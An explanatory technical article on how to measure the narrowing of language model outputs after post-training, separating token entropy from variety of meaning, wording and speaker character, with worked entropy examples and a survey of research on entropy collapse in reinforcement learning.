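# Token entropy, variety of meaning and range of characters as measures of how far a language model has narrowed

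## What it means for a language model to narrow

A language model narrows when its outputs become less varied. Models tend to give more similar answers after the later stages of training than before them. The engineers who run those stages mostly watch token entropy, which usually drops during reinforcement learning, often fast. People then interpret the drop as narrowing in general, which may be right but treats different kinds of variety as one. A model could lose variety in its words but not in its ideas, or keep both and still lose the ability to imitate most of the speakers it once could.

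### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand random draws, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time.

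A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower values favour likely tokens and higher values make unlikely tokens more probable.

Entropy measures how uncertain a draw is. Multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the products and change the sign:

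H = −Σ p ln p

If four tokens each have a probability of 25 per cent, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one token has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to about 0.17, and about 0.14 of that comes from the three tokens that together appear only 3 per cent of the time. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. It is called the effective number, and it is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.18 in the second.

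Token entropy is this quantity averaged over every position in a model's answers. It depends on the temperature as well as on the model. At a temperature of 2, the lopsided example has one token at 77 per cent and three at about 8 per cent each, and its effective number rises from 1.18 to 2.2 without any retraining. A comparison between two models therefore needs the same temperature for both.

### From base model to assistant

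A language model is first trained simply to predict text, which produces a base model. A base model will continue a recipe or a forum argument, but it does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into a model that answers them reliably.

Olmo 3 is a good example because its developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the stages for the version that reasons before it answers. The base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trained it to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers, all from two other models. Preference training used about 200,000 pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, in which the model writes several answers, each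 answer gets a score, and training makes the tokens of the high-scoring answers more probable.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that kinds of reinforcement learning differ mainly in where the score comes from. It can come from human judgements (RLHF), another AI model's judgements (RLAIF), or a program that checks whether the answer is right (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). RLVR suits mathematics and code, where a program can do the checking. This literature calls the model a "policy" and each token an "action", so "policy entropy" means token entropy.

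### Four levels at which a model can narrow

The first level is tokens. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by RLVR and plotted its token entropy. The entropy began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and soon settled close to zero. The effective number of tokens per position therefore fell from roughly 1.3 to roughly 1, so the model had little choice at the average position even before training.

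Wording and style can narrow too. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, gives the example of models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry. Such a model has narrowed in form, even if it still writes poems on many subjects.

Stories are a convenient way to test variety of meaning. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions write stories that open with "Once upon a time". A separate model labelled each story by attributes such as the main character's name, the place and the genre. The labels varied much less for the post-trained models' stories. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models' stories were the less varied.

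The fourth level is character, meaning the traits, views and manner of the speaker that a text implies. Given an unsigned forum post that breaks off halfway, a base model might finish it once as a bored teenager and the next time as a retired nurse. If, after post-training, the model always finishes the same post as the same courteous helper, it has narrowed in character, even if the helper's sentences differ every time.

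A language model's writing can become more varied in wording while becoming less varied in meaning, so measuring only wording can miss the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues gave Olmo 3 creative-writing prompts and measured the variety of the stories in both ways. For wording, they counted distinct word sequences. For meaning, they had a separate model turn each story into a vector and averaged the distances between the vectors. Between the base model and the final post-trained reasoning version, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

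Whether we measure tokens, meaning or characters, variety among answers to a single prompt is different from variety between answers to different prompts. A pocket calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, but gives many different answers to different sums. A chatbot that opens every reply with one of ten stock phrases, whatever the question, varies its openings on a single prompt but hardly varies them more across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) defined both kinds of variety formally in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For within-prompt diversity, they scored each set of 16 answers and averaged the 500 scores. For across-prompt diversity, they took the first answer to each prompt and scored those 500 answers as one set. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, RLHF substantially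 reduced within-prompt diversity, but across-prompt diversity fell only on some of their measures.

A model's default characters also differ from its character range. Default characters are the spread of speakers a model shows when nobody has asked for one, and character range is the spread it can play on request. A model that answers every ordinary question as the same assistant has a narrow default, but it may or may not be able to write convincingly as someone else, such as a medieval tax collector.

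### Why token entropy became the usual gauge

Engineers track token entropy during training more often than variety of meaning, mainly because it takes less computation. A training run already computes next-token probabilities to sample answers and update the model, so the entropy takes one more sum over numbers already in memory. Measuring variety of meaning takes many finished answers to the same prompt and a second system to compare them, which few engineers would do every few steps of a run. Springer and colleagues, for instance, had a judge model label every story on eight attributes.

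Researchers in reinforcement learning have also long treated policy entropy as a sign of how much a system still explores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives the usual interpretation for language models, that a high-entropy policy produces more varied responses when sampled. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a strong positive correlation between a model's entropy and the diversity of its responses during RLVR on mathematics.

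Token entropy also falls early and visibly in training. The best-known study of this is by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They ran RLVR on 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems, and tracked entropy on batches of training prompts. Averaged over the models, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the shares were 94 and 93 per cent.

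They then plotted performance against entropy and found that one curve with two fitted constants described each run:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is the score on validation problems and H is the token entropy. Since exp(H) is the effective number of tokens, the equation implies that the score rises linearly as that number falls towards 1. At zero entropy the score reaches its ceiling, b − a. With invented constants a = 0.5 and b = 1.2, a model that starts at an entropy of 0.25 scores about 56 per cent and cannot exceed 70 per cent. Cui and colleagues describe this as the model trading entropy for reward. Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely.

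Cui and colleagues fitted the curve's constants for the Qwen2.5 models on the first 36 steps only and predicted the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. The forecast is impressive, but it leaves open whether the fall in entropy causes the gain, because two quantities that both move quickly and then flatten out will often fit a smooth curve against each other whether or not one drives the other. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relation may not be universal, since other groups saw different patterns with other starting models or other kinds of training data.

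When they limited the updates on the few tokens that did most to lower entropy, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 45.8 per cent for ordinary training, and entropy stayed far higher. Jin and colleagues got a similar result by adding a bonus for entropy whenever it dropped below its level before training. Accuracy on a hard mathematics competition kept rising and ended above that of the run without the bonus. So entropy falls if nothing is done to prevent it, but a model can improve without that fall.

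Low entropy is not always a bad sign. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from post-training runs, describes some low-entropy runs that were sharpening productively and one run that kept its entropy up but had accuracy that zigzagged. It advises reading entropy alongside validation scores. Entropy is used there to judge whether training is going well, which is a separate question from whether the model's ideas or characters have narrowed. It may not even be tracked at the stage when that narrowing happens. In Karouzos and colleagues' measurements, supervised fine-tuning removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning in the reasoning version of Olmo 3, while versions that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent of it on average.

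*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a manuscript on the website of the research group EleutherAI, makes the same distinction between the diversity of token predictions and the diversity of finished outputs. It starts from the common complaint that ChatGPT seems to know only a few jokes. Supervised and reward-based training affected the two kinds of diversity differently.

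### Who needs the answer

Variety matters most directly to people who sample many attempts at a problem. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both are right 50 per cent of the time on a single try. With 16 tries per problem, the first almost always finds a correct answer, while the second is still at 50 per cent. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and narrowing can raise pass@1 while leaving pass@16 unchanged or lowering it. On the school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model was right on 56 per cent of single attempts and the reasoning version on 93 per cent, but with 16 attempts every version they tested reached between 94 and 97 per cent. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that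 a model in reinforcement learning eventually solved fewer questions than its base model. It also gave fewer distinct answers, even to questions it had not yet solved, where it needed new guesses.

Others worry about uniform output, because so many people now write and think with the help of the same few models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79 per cent of cases the answers had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. They also found strong resemblance between different companies' models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always look alike next to answers to unrelated ones. When they compared only answers to the same request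 that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs passed 0.8. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of the similarity, but nobody has collected human answers to the same requests to show how much of it is unusual.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that different models give similar answers. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. But these models had already been through post-training, so showing that they had narrowed would require the same count from the same models before post-training. Perhaps many people would also compare time to a river.

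The last group concerns whether training removes a model's other characters or only hides them. If it only hides them, the model is narrow only by default, and a suitable prompt should bring them back. No prompt will bring them back if they are gone. The closest evidence so far is about variety of meaning, and it is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised the measured diversity of responses. Springer and colleagues also got more varied stories by asking for several at once, but the post-trained models' stories were still less varied than those of their base models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that inference-time changes alone cannot repair the loss, but they tested switching off the model's reasoning before it answered, not prompting it for variety.

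## How one entropy figure mixes meaning, wording and character

If you ask a model several times for the best way to travel from London to Paris, some answers may recommend the train and others the plane. Or they may all recommend the train, but in different words or in the voices of different people. Differences in meaning, wording and character all make the answers less predictable and so add to their entropy, but the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

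That total is response entropy, the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers to one prompt. The formula is the same as for tokens, except that each p is the probability of a complete answer. Base-2 logarithms make the sums easier here and give entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and n equally likely options have log₂ n bits, so eight options have three. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

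### Meaning plus wording

Sort all the possible answers into groups so that the answers in a group mean the same thing. The probability of an answer, y, is the probability of its meaning, m, times the probability of that wording among answers with that meaning:

p(y) = p(m) × p(y | m)

If a model recommends the train a quarter of the time, and one in eight of its train answers uses a particular wording, the model gives that exact answer one time in 32. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

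−log₂ p(y) = −log₂ p(m) − log₂ p(y | m)

Entropy is the average of −log₂ p(y) over the answers the model gives. Averaging both sides therefore produces

H(Y) = H(M) + Σ p(m) H(Y | m)

The chain rule for entropy states that response entropy equals the entropy over meanings plus the average entropy over wordings within each meaning, weighted by how often the model expresses that meaning. The rule is exact for any grouping that puts each answer in only one group. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) split mathematical solutions by whether they are correct, then apply the rule to groups of solutions that use the same strategy. They add that if a judge sometimes sorts the same answer into different groups, the sum exceeds response entropy by the amount of the judge's own uncertainty.

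Wording can be a large part of the total. Sivan and Tsodyks (2024), in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*, separated meaning from wording in 20 autobiographical stories told aloud. They used a language model's probabilities to calculate how many bits each clause carried, given the story up to that point, then repeated the calculation after giving the model a paraphrase of the whole story. Because the paraphrase supplied the meaning, the remaining bits had to come from wording. One clause in a story about the boy scouts carried 25.2 bits without the paraphrase and 14.0 with it, which leaves 11.2 for meaning. The average clause carried about 40 bits, and roughly half were meaning. Estimates for single clauses are less reliable, since a few came out with less than zero bits of meaning. The split may also differ between people telling stories and chatbots giving advice.

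### Three models, one prompt

Suppose three models answer the London to Paris question, each with a fixed set of equally likely answers. Model A recommends the train, plane, coach or ferry, and has eight ways of wording each recommendation. Model B always recommends the train but has 32 ways of wording it. Model C makes all four recommendations but has only one way of wording each. Every answer is 20 tokens long.

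| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wordings per meaning | 8 | 32 | 1 |
| Entropy over meanings | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Average entropy over wordings | 3 bits | 5 bits | 0 bits |
| Response entropy | 5 bits | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Bits per token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Training that turned model A into B would remove three of A's four recommendations without changing the bits per token in the last row. Training that turned A into C would cut the bits per token by 60 per cent, which looks like collapse, but a traveller would still get the same four suggestions.

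If model A adds the same polite closing paragraph to every answer, bringing its answers to 50 tokens, its response entropy is still 5 bits, because the new paragraph never varies. Its bits per token fall from 0.25 to 0.10, the same as C's. So a figure of 0.10 can come from a model that lost all its variety of wording or from one that only became more long-winded.

Real training runs can resemble the change from A to C. Yu and colleagues compared six versions of RLVR and found that one of them, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training. The trained model still had 84 to 86 per cent of the base model's effective number of correct strategies. This was the lowest share of the six, but the loss was far smaller than one would expect from an entropy near zero.

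### From token entropies to response entropy

The chain rule also applies to the tokens within an answer. Response entropy equals the entropy of the first token, plus the expected entropy of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use this to justify estimating response entropy by sampling some answers, adding up the token entropies along each, and averaging the sums. In model C, for instance, all 2 bits might come from the word that names the means of transport, with no uncertainty at the other 19 positions.

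The sum of token entropies along a single answer can be far from the response entropy. Suppose a model answers the question "Should I take the train?" with "No" half the time, and otherwise with "Yes" and one of eight equally likely explanations. The choice between yes and no has 1 bit of entropy, and the choice of explanation has 3. The sum is therefore 1 bit along the "No" answer and 4 bits along any "Yes" answer, for an average of 2.5. The response entropy, calculated from the probabilities of the nine possible answers, is also 2.5 bits, because half the probability is on an answer with a surprisal of 1 bit and half is on answers with a surprisal of 4 bits.

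Training software usually divides the sum by length, and there is more than one way to do that. Suppose the "No" answer takes 2 tokens, including the end marker, and each "Yes" answer takes 20. Pooling the tokens means dividing the average sum, 2.5 bits, by the average length, 11 tokens, which gives about 0.23 bits per token. Averaging within each answer first gives 0.5 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes". Averaging those across answers then gives 0.35, which is about 50% higher for the same model.

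Multiplying the pooled average by the average length recovers the response entropy of 2.5 bits. Multiplying the per-answer average by the same length gives 3.85 bits, which is wrong because that average gives short answers too much weight. Yu and colleagues define token entropy as the per-answer average. The source code of verl, a reinforcement learning library, has separate settings for pooled averages, per-answer averages and per-answer sums when combining token losses. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes its entropy figure as the average over token predictions across generated answers, which could fit either method. The trainer logs mean answer length separately, so anyone who knows which average it uses can check whether length changed at the same time.

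Leaving connectives and formatting out of token entropy would not isolate meaning, because the remaining tokens still include choices between synonyms and the connectives matter to what follows. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) uses the chain rule at each position of a model's reasoning to separate connectives and formatting from everything else, with a list of 71 connectives such as "wait" and "thus". In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model working on school mathematics, 38 per cent of the token entropy concerned whether a connective or formatting token came next, and which one. In the same model, knowing which connective had just appeared removed 0.81 nats of uncertainty about the next content token, so "wait" and "thus" are often followed by different content.

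### Longer answers look narrower

In the example of the polite closing paragraph, the extra tokens had no entropy. In real models, next-token uncertainty tends to fall as an answer goes on. Yang and colleagues measured the effective number of tokens per position, which they call the branching factor, and found this decline in both base and post-trained models. To see whether the model's own text was responsible, they replaced the start of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The effective number jumped at the point of replacement and then fell again. Training that makes answers longer can therefore lower the average entropy per token both by spreading the same choices over more tokens and by adding tokens at the end, where the model is most certain.

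Cutting all answers to the same length before comparing them removes the effect of length. When Yang and colleagues did this on multiple-choice exam questions, reasoning models still had a lower effective number than ordinary chat models at every length. Length therefore does not explain the whole gap, but this comparison cannot show whether the reasoning models lost variety in meaning or in wording.

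Shorter answers distort the average in the other direction. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its entropy dropped sharply. Adding a reward for correct formatting kept length and entropy closer to their starting values, and the two versions ended with similar accuracy. If length and pooled token entropy both halve, response entropy falls to a quarter of its earlier value, so the logged average understates the loss in a run like the one without the formatting reward.

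A model with very low average token entropy can also give many different answers. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports token entropies of 0.065 to 0.095 for models after RLVR, but their final-answer entropy on mathematics problems was between 1.6 and 4.9, equivalent to at least several equally likely answers. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports one RLVR model whose token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while its final-answer entropy halved.

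### Ten characters in a long answer

Characters need a slightly different calculation, because a text seldom settles who is speaking. "Take the train, it's quicker" could come from a bored teenager or a retired nurse. Suppose that a model with no instructions about who to be first picks a character, C, and then writes an answer, Y, as that character. There are two ways to add up the uncertainty about the pair. Starting with the character gives H(C) + H(Y | C), and starting with the answer gives H(Y) + H(C | Y), where H(C | Y) is the doubt about the speaker that remains after reading the answer. The two totals must be equal, so

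H(Y) = H(Y | C) + [H(C) − H(C | Y)]

The term H(Y | C) is the average entropy within a character. The bracket is the mutual information between answer and character, or how much the answer reveals about which character is speaking. This is separate from the mutual information between a prompt and a model's reasoning. *On the Entropy of General Mixture Distributions* (Lee, 2026) proves the same identity for continuous variables and shows that the bracket can never exceed H(C), because the uncertainty about the character that remains after seeing the answer is never negative. The bracket equals H(C) only if every answer identifies its character, and it is zero if all the characters write alike.

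Ten equally likely characters have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is the most they can add to a whole answer, however different they are. Over 500 tokens, this is less than 0.007 bits per token, or about 0.005 nats. Papamichalis and Ruane measured average token entropies between 0.09 and 0.56 nats for 1.5-billion-parameter models writing out their own reasoning. If a model like these lost nine of its ten characters and nothing else changed, its average token entropy would fall by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on where it started.

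Losing ten characters would change token entropy too little to notice on a training chart. Across six reinforcement learning runs on smaller models, Papamichalis and Ruane found that token entropy changed by an average of −0.05 ± 0.03 nats. The uncertainty alone is six times the effect of losing ten characters. Even a much larger number of characters would add little, because entropy grows only with the logarithm of their number. Twenty independent yes-or-no traits would make about a million characters, but they would add at most 20 bits to an answer, or 0.04 bits (about 0.03 nats) per token, which is roughly the size of the uncertainty.

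These are upper limits, and characters who write alike contribute less. *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (2017) gives a tighter bound that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how strongly a typical answer from one character points to that character over another. For ten equally likely characters with the same divergence d, in nats, between every pair, the most that they can add is

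−ln [(1 + 9e^(−d)) / 10]

When d = 1, a typical answer is about 2.7 times as likely to come from its own character as from any other given character. The bound is then 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, about a third of the 3.32 bits possible when every answer identifies its character.

The effect is easier to see in short answers. Over 20 tokens, 3.32 bits would be 0.17 bits per token, which is large enough to notice, but the chart still wouldn't show whether the model had lost characters or wordings. The calculation also covers only the characters a model adopts by default. It leaves out the range of characters the model can play on request, because a prompt that names the speaker leaves no uncertainty about who it is.

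So a model could lose its whole mixture of default characters while the logged average barely moved. The average may still fall in practice, because the variety within each character may fall too. Yang and colleagues found that post-training usually cuts the effective number of tokens per position by a factor of two to five, a loss of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. Losing a million characters would account for only 0.04 bits per token of that in a 500-token answer. Nearly all of the fall must therefore come from variety within characters, either because each character became more predictable or because the model now favours characters whose text was already predictable.

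Average entropy per token could rise as characters disappear. Suppose nine of ten equally likely characters each have 170 bits of entropy in a 500-token answer, and the tenth, a rambling storyteller, has 200. The mixture has at most about 176 bits, or 0.35 bits per token. If training leaves only the storyteller, the average rises to 0.40.

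## Setting up the comparison and measuring token entropy

Measuring how far a model has narrowed requires at least two copies of it, one from before the training in question and one from after. Everything else must match, including the prompts, the number of answers and the sampling settings. The same sampled answers can then be used to measure token entropy, variety of wording and meaning, and range of characters.

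### Models, prompts and samples

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in training. The most informative set to compare is the base model, the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and several from the reinforcement learning run. A comparison that starts just before reinforcement learning misses any narrowing from the earlier stages, which can be large. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning cut the effective number of tokens per position by 42.3 per cent, against 20.5 per cent for preference training. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference training cut it more (25.6 per cent against 14.9). Both results rest on continuations of only 11 story plots, so which stage had the larger effect may not mean much.

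All the checkpoints should come from one model family. Families split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens spreads the same choices over fewer tokens, which raises its average entropy per token.

Prompts should come from three places: the training problems, unseen problems of the same kind, and requests unlike anything in the reinforcement learning run. For a model trained on mathematics, the last group could be requests for stories, advice and opinions. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy estimated on training prompts carried over well to unseen data such as test sets, so the first two groups will often give similar entropy. The third may not, because entropy differs a good deal between kinds of task.

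Fifty answers per prompt, the number Yang and colleagues used, is reasonable. An idea that a model produces 2 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50 answers, but only a 28 per cent chance in 16.

The temperature should be 1 for every checkpoint, because lower temperatures can hide the difference between two models. At a temperature of 1, Yang and colleagues usually found at least a twofold gap between base and post-trained Llama models. At 0.6, on science and mathematics questions, the base 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an effective number of 1.31, and its post-trained version had 1.28.

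Truncation also affects token entropy. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest. Yang and colleagues set p to 0.9, partly because base models often produce incoherent text without truncation. If one token has 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each, this setting discards the three, and the entropy at that position falls from 0.17 to zero. If four tokens have 25 per cent each, it keeps them all, and the entropy stays at 1.39. Truncation therefore removes more of the entropy at positions where one token has most of the probability. The truncation setting should be the same for every checkpoint, and the entropy should be calculated from the distribution that the software sampled from.

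A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Post-trained models are trained with one and base models are not. Yang and colleagues gave the template only to the post-trained models. This compares each model as people normally use it, but it changes the prompt along with the model. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, gave their base models a plain-text imitation with "User" and "Assistant" as labels. It is best to run the base model both ways and report both results, to show how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

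The last choice is whether to count reasoning text, the working that some models write before their answer. Wang and colleagues counted all of it. Yang and colleagues left models with a switchable reasoning mode out of one comparison because those models behave differently. Averaging over reasoning and answer together can hide a change in the answer. Suppose a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning at 0.3 nats each and then a 500-token answer at 0.1. If the answer's entropy fell to zero, the average over all the tokens would fall by less than 2 per cent. It is therefore better to report the reasoning and the answer separately.

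### Exact sums and cheaper estimates

Computing token entropy exactly requires running the model over each sampled answer, taking the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, and adding up −p ln p. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer needs 100 million probabilities. Each sum is exact for the text that precedes it, but the average of these sums still depends on which answers were sampled.

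The estimate that takes less computation uses only the probability p of the token that was drawn, and records −ln p. It is correct on average, but its values vary widely between draws. In the 97 per cent example, 97 draws in 100 give 0.03 and the other three give 4.6, which averages to the correct 0.17. In 50 draws there is a 22 per cent chance of never seeing a rare token, and the estimate is then 0.03. A small sample therefore usually gives a figure that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high. Yang and colleagues found that the estimate for one Llama model rose steadily as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, and they warn against using it on long answers with few samples.

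Their own method uses exact sums for short answers and the log-probability of the whole answer for long ones. They justify this with a theorem that the two averages converge as an answer gets longer, and in their tests the gap shrank quickly. But the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same warning seems to apply to their long-answer figure. The exact sum is the better choice when there is enough compute for it.

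Training software also complicates the measurement, because it often draws a batch of answers, updates the model several times, and computes the updated model's entropy on text that the older copy wrote. Wang and colleagues deliberately did something similar by having every earlier checkpoint score answers from the fully trained model. Differences between checkpoints then come from the models, not the text, but the early checkpoints are scored on answers they might never have written.

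### The branching factor

To define the branching factor, their name for the effective number of tokens per position, Yang and colleagues picture all the answers a model might give as a tree that splits at every token, and ask how many equal branches per split would produce the same total uncertainty:

B = exp(H(Y) / N)

H(Y) is the response entropy in nats and N is the length in tokens. To estimate B, they sample 50 answers to a prompt, divide each answer's total entropy by its length, average the results and take the exponential. They then average B over prompts. Dividing by each answer's own length gives short answers extra weight, as in the "No" and "Yes" example.

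Small differences in the branching factor B compound over an answer. Halving it makes the effective number of 20-token answers about a million times smaller. The branching factor still doesn't separate variety of meaning from variety of wording, so models A and B from the London to Paris example both have a branching factor of 1.19.

The two- to fivefold drop after post-training is an overall figure for the Llama models. At the first few positions, the branching factor could fall from about 12 to about 1.2, so a base model might have a dozen likely ways to begin its reply and the post-trained model little more than one. The ratio of the base model's branching factor to the post-trained model's was highest, at about ten, when the prompt was a string of random characters. Post-training had a much larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

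To find out where the certainty comes from, Yang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write answers, with a small post-trained model supplying the next word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of the substitutions came early, and the branching factor dropped after them. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", and that the base model was already predictable after such an opening.

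The experiment shows that a base model can write this predictably. It is weaker evidence that post-training works the same way. The procedure also overrides the base model where it is least certain, which might by itself lower the branching factor. Still, if a few opening words can lower a base model's branching factor, a chat template might too, so part of the gap between a base model without a template and a post-trained model with one may come from the template.

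### Why reinforcement learning lowers token entropy

At each position the model gives every token a score, called a logit, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the scores according to the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its score. Entropy falls when the tokens whose scores rise are mostly those that were already likely.

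Suppose a model has three options for the first word of its solution to an algebra problem. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| First word | Probability | Log-probability | Chance of a right answer | Advantage | Probability after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.733 |
| Expand | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.189 |
| Substitute | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.078 |

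The model is right 70 per cent of the time overall, so each word's advantage is its own chance minus 0.7. The entropy at this position is 0.80 nats. In the simplest idealised update, each score changes by the advantage times a step size, η. As *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives step by step, the change in entropy is then approximately

ΔH ≈ −Σ p (ln p + H) × ηA = −η Cov(ln p, A)

The term ln p + H is positive for "Factor" (0.45) and negative for "Expand" (−0.81) and "Substitute" (−1.50). Multiplying each value by the word's probability and advantage, then adding the results, gives a covariance of 0.122. With a step size of 0.5, the formula gives a predicted fall in entropy of 0.061. Recomputing the entropy from the last column gives the same fall, from 0.80 to 0.74. About three fifths of the fall comes from "Substitute", the word that mostly leads to wrong answers.

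Suppose instead that the chances of a right answer are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that the rarest word is the best. The advantages become −0.08, +0.12 and +0.32, the covariance is −0.092, and entropy rises to 0.85. So reinforcement learning can raise entropy when a model favours the wrong words.

In a real run, the model learns from the tokens it samples, which Hao and colleagues sort into four cases. A token counts as likely here if its probability is above e^(−H), which is 0.45 in the example.

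| | Token in a right answer | Token in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

A model mostly samples its likely tokens, and when it is reasonably good at the task, these tokens often appear in right answers. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on right answers but stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones. Xu and colleagues added up the estimated entropy changes for every token in a run and found that decreases far outweighed increases during the first 50 steps, when entropy dropped.

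The same formula applies to whole answers, with the probability of an answer replacing that of a token. *No Free Lunch* (2025) uses it to show that the covariance is positive when the reward is the model's own confidence in its answer. Each update therefore lowers the entropy of the model's answers, whether or not they are right.

The covariance explains the direction of the change in entropy better than its size. Cui and colleagues report that it matched the measured change exactly, but Hao and colleagues found almost no relation between the two for individual tokens during ordinary training, with correlations of 0.05 or less in three models. Their own formula, which also includes clipping and the entropy at each position, reached about 0.4. They attribute the difference to Cui and colleagues' assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch.

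### A minority of tokens holds most of the entropy

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, answer competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy at more than a million token positions. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at about half of the positions and above 0.672 nats at a fifth of them, so the top fifth had at least 25 times as much total entropy as the bottom half. The high-entropy tokens were often words that begin an argument or change its direction, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The low-entropy tokens mostly completed a word, a code fragment or a formula.

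These positions also affect the result more. Lowering the temperature only where entropy was above 0.672 hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it everywhere else. Wang and colleagues then ran RLVR on a 32-billion-parameter base model, updating on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. The model reached 63.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, against 55.8 per cent when they used every token.

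It is less clear which tokens cause the collapse. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, attribute it to early overconfidence at a few decision points, and they sustained diversity by restraining about 5 per cent of tokens. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, attribute it to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with at least 99 per cent probability. When they left these tokens out of training, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models they tested.

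The two accounts may be compatible. If one token has a probability of 99 per cent and a single alternative has the rest, the entropy at that position is only 0.056 nats, so training on it can't directly remove much. But the same network predicts every position, and pushing thousands of near-certain tokens closer to 100 per cent could make the model more certain elsewhere. Neither result directly tests whether this happens.

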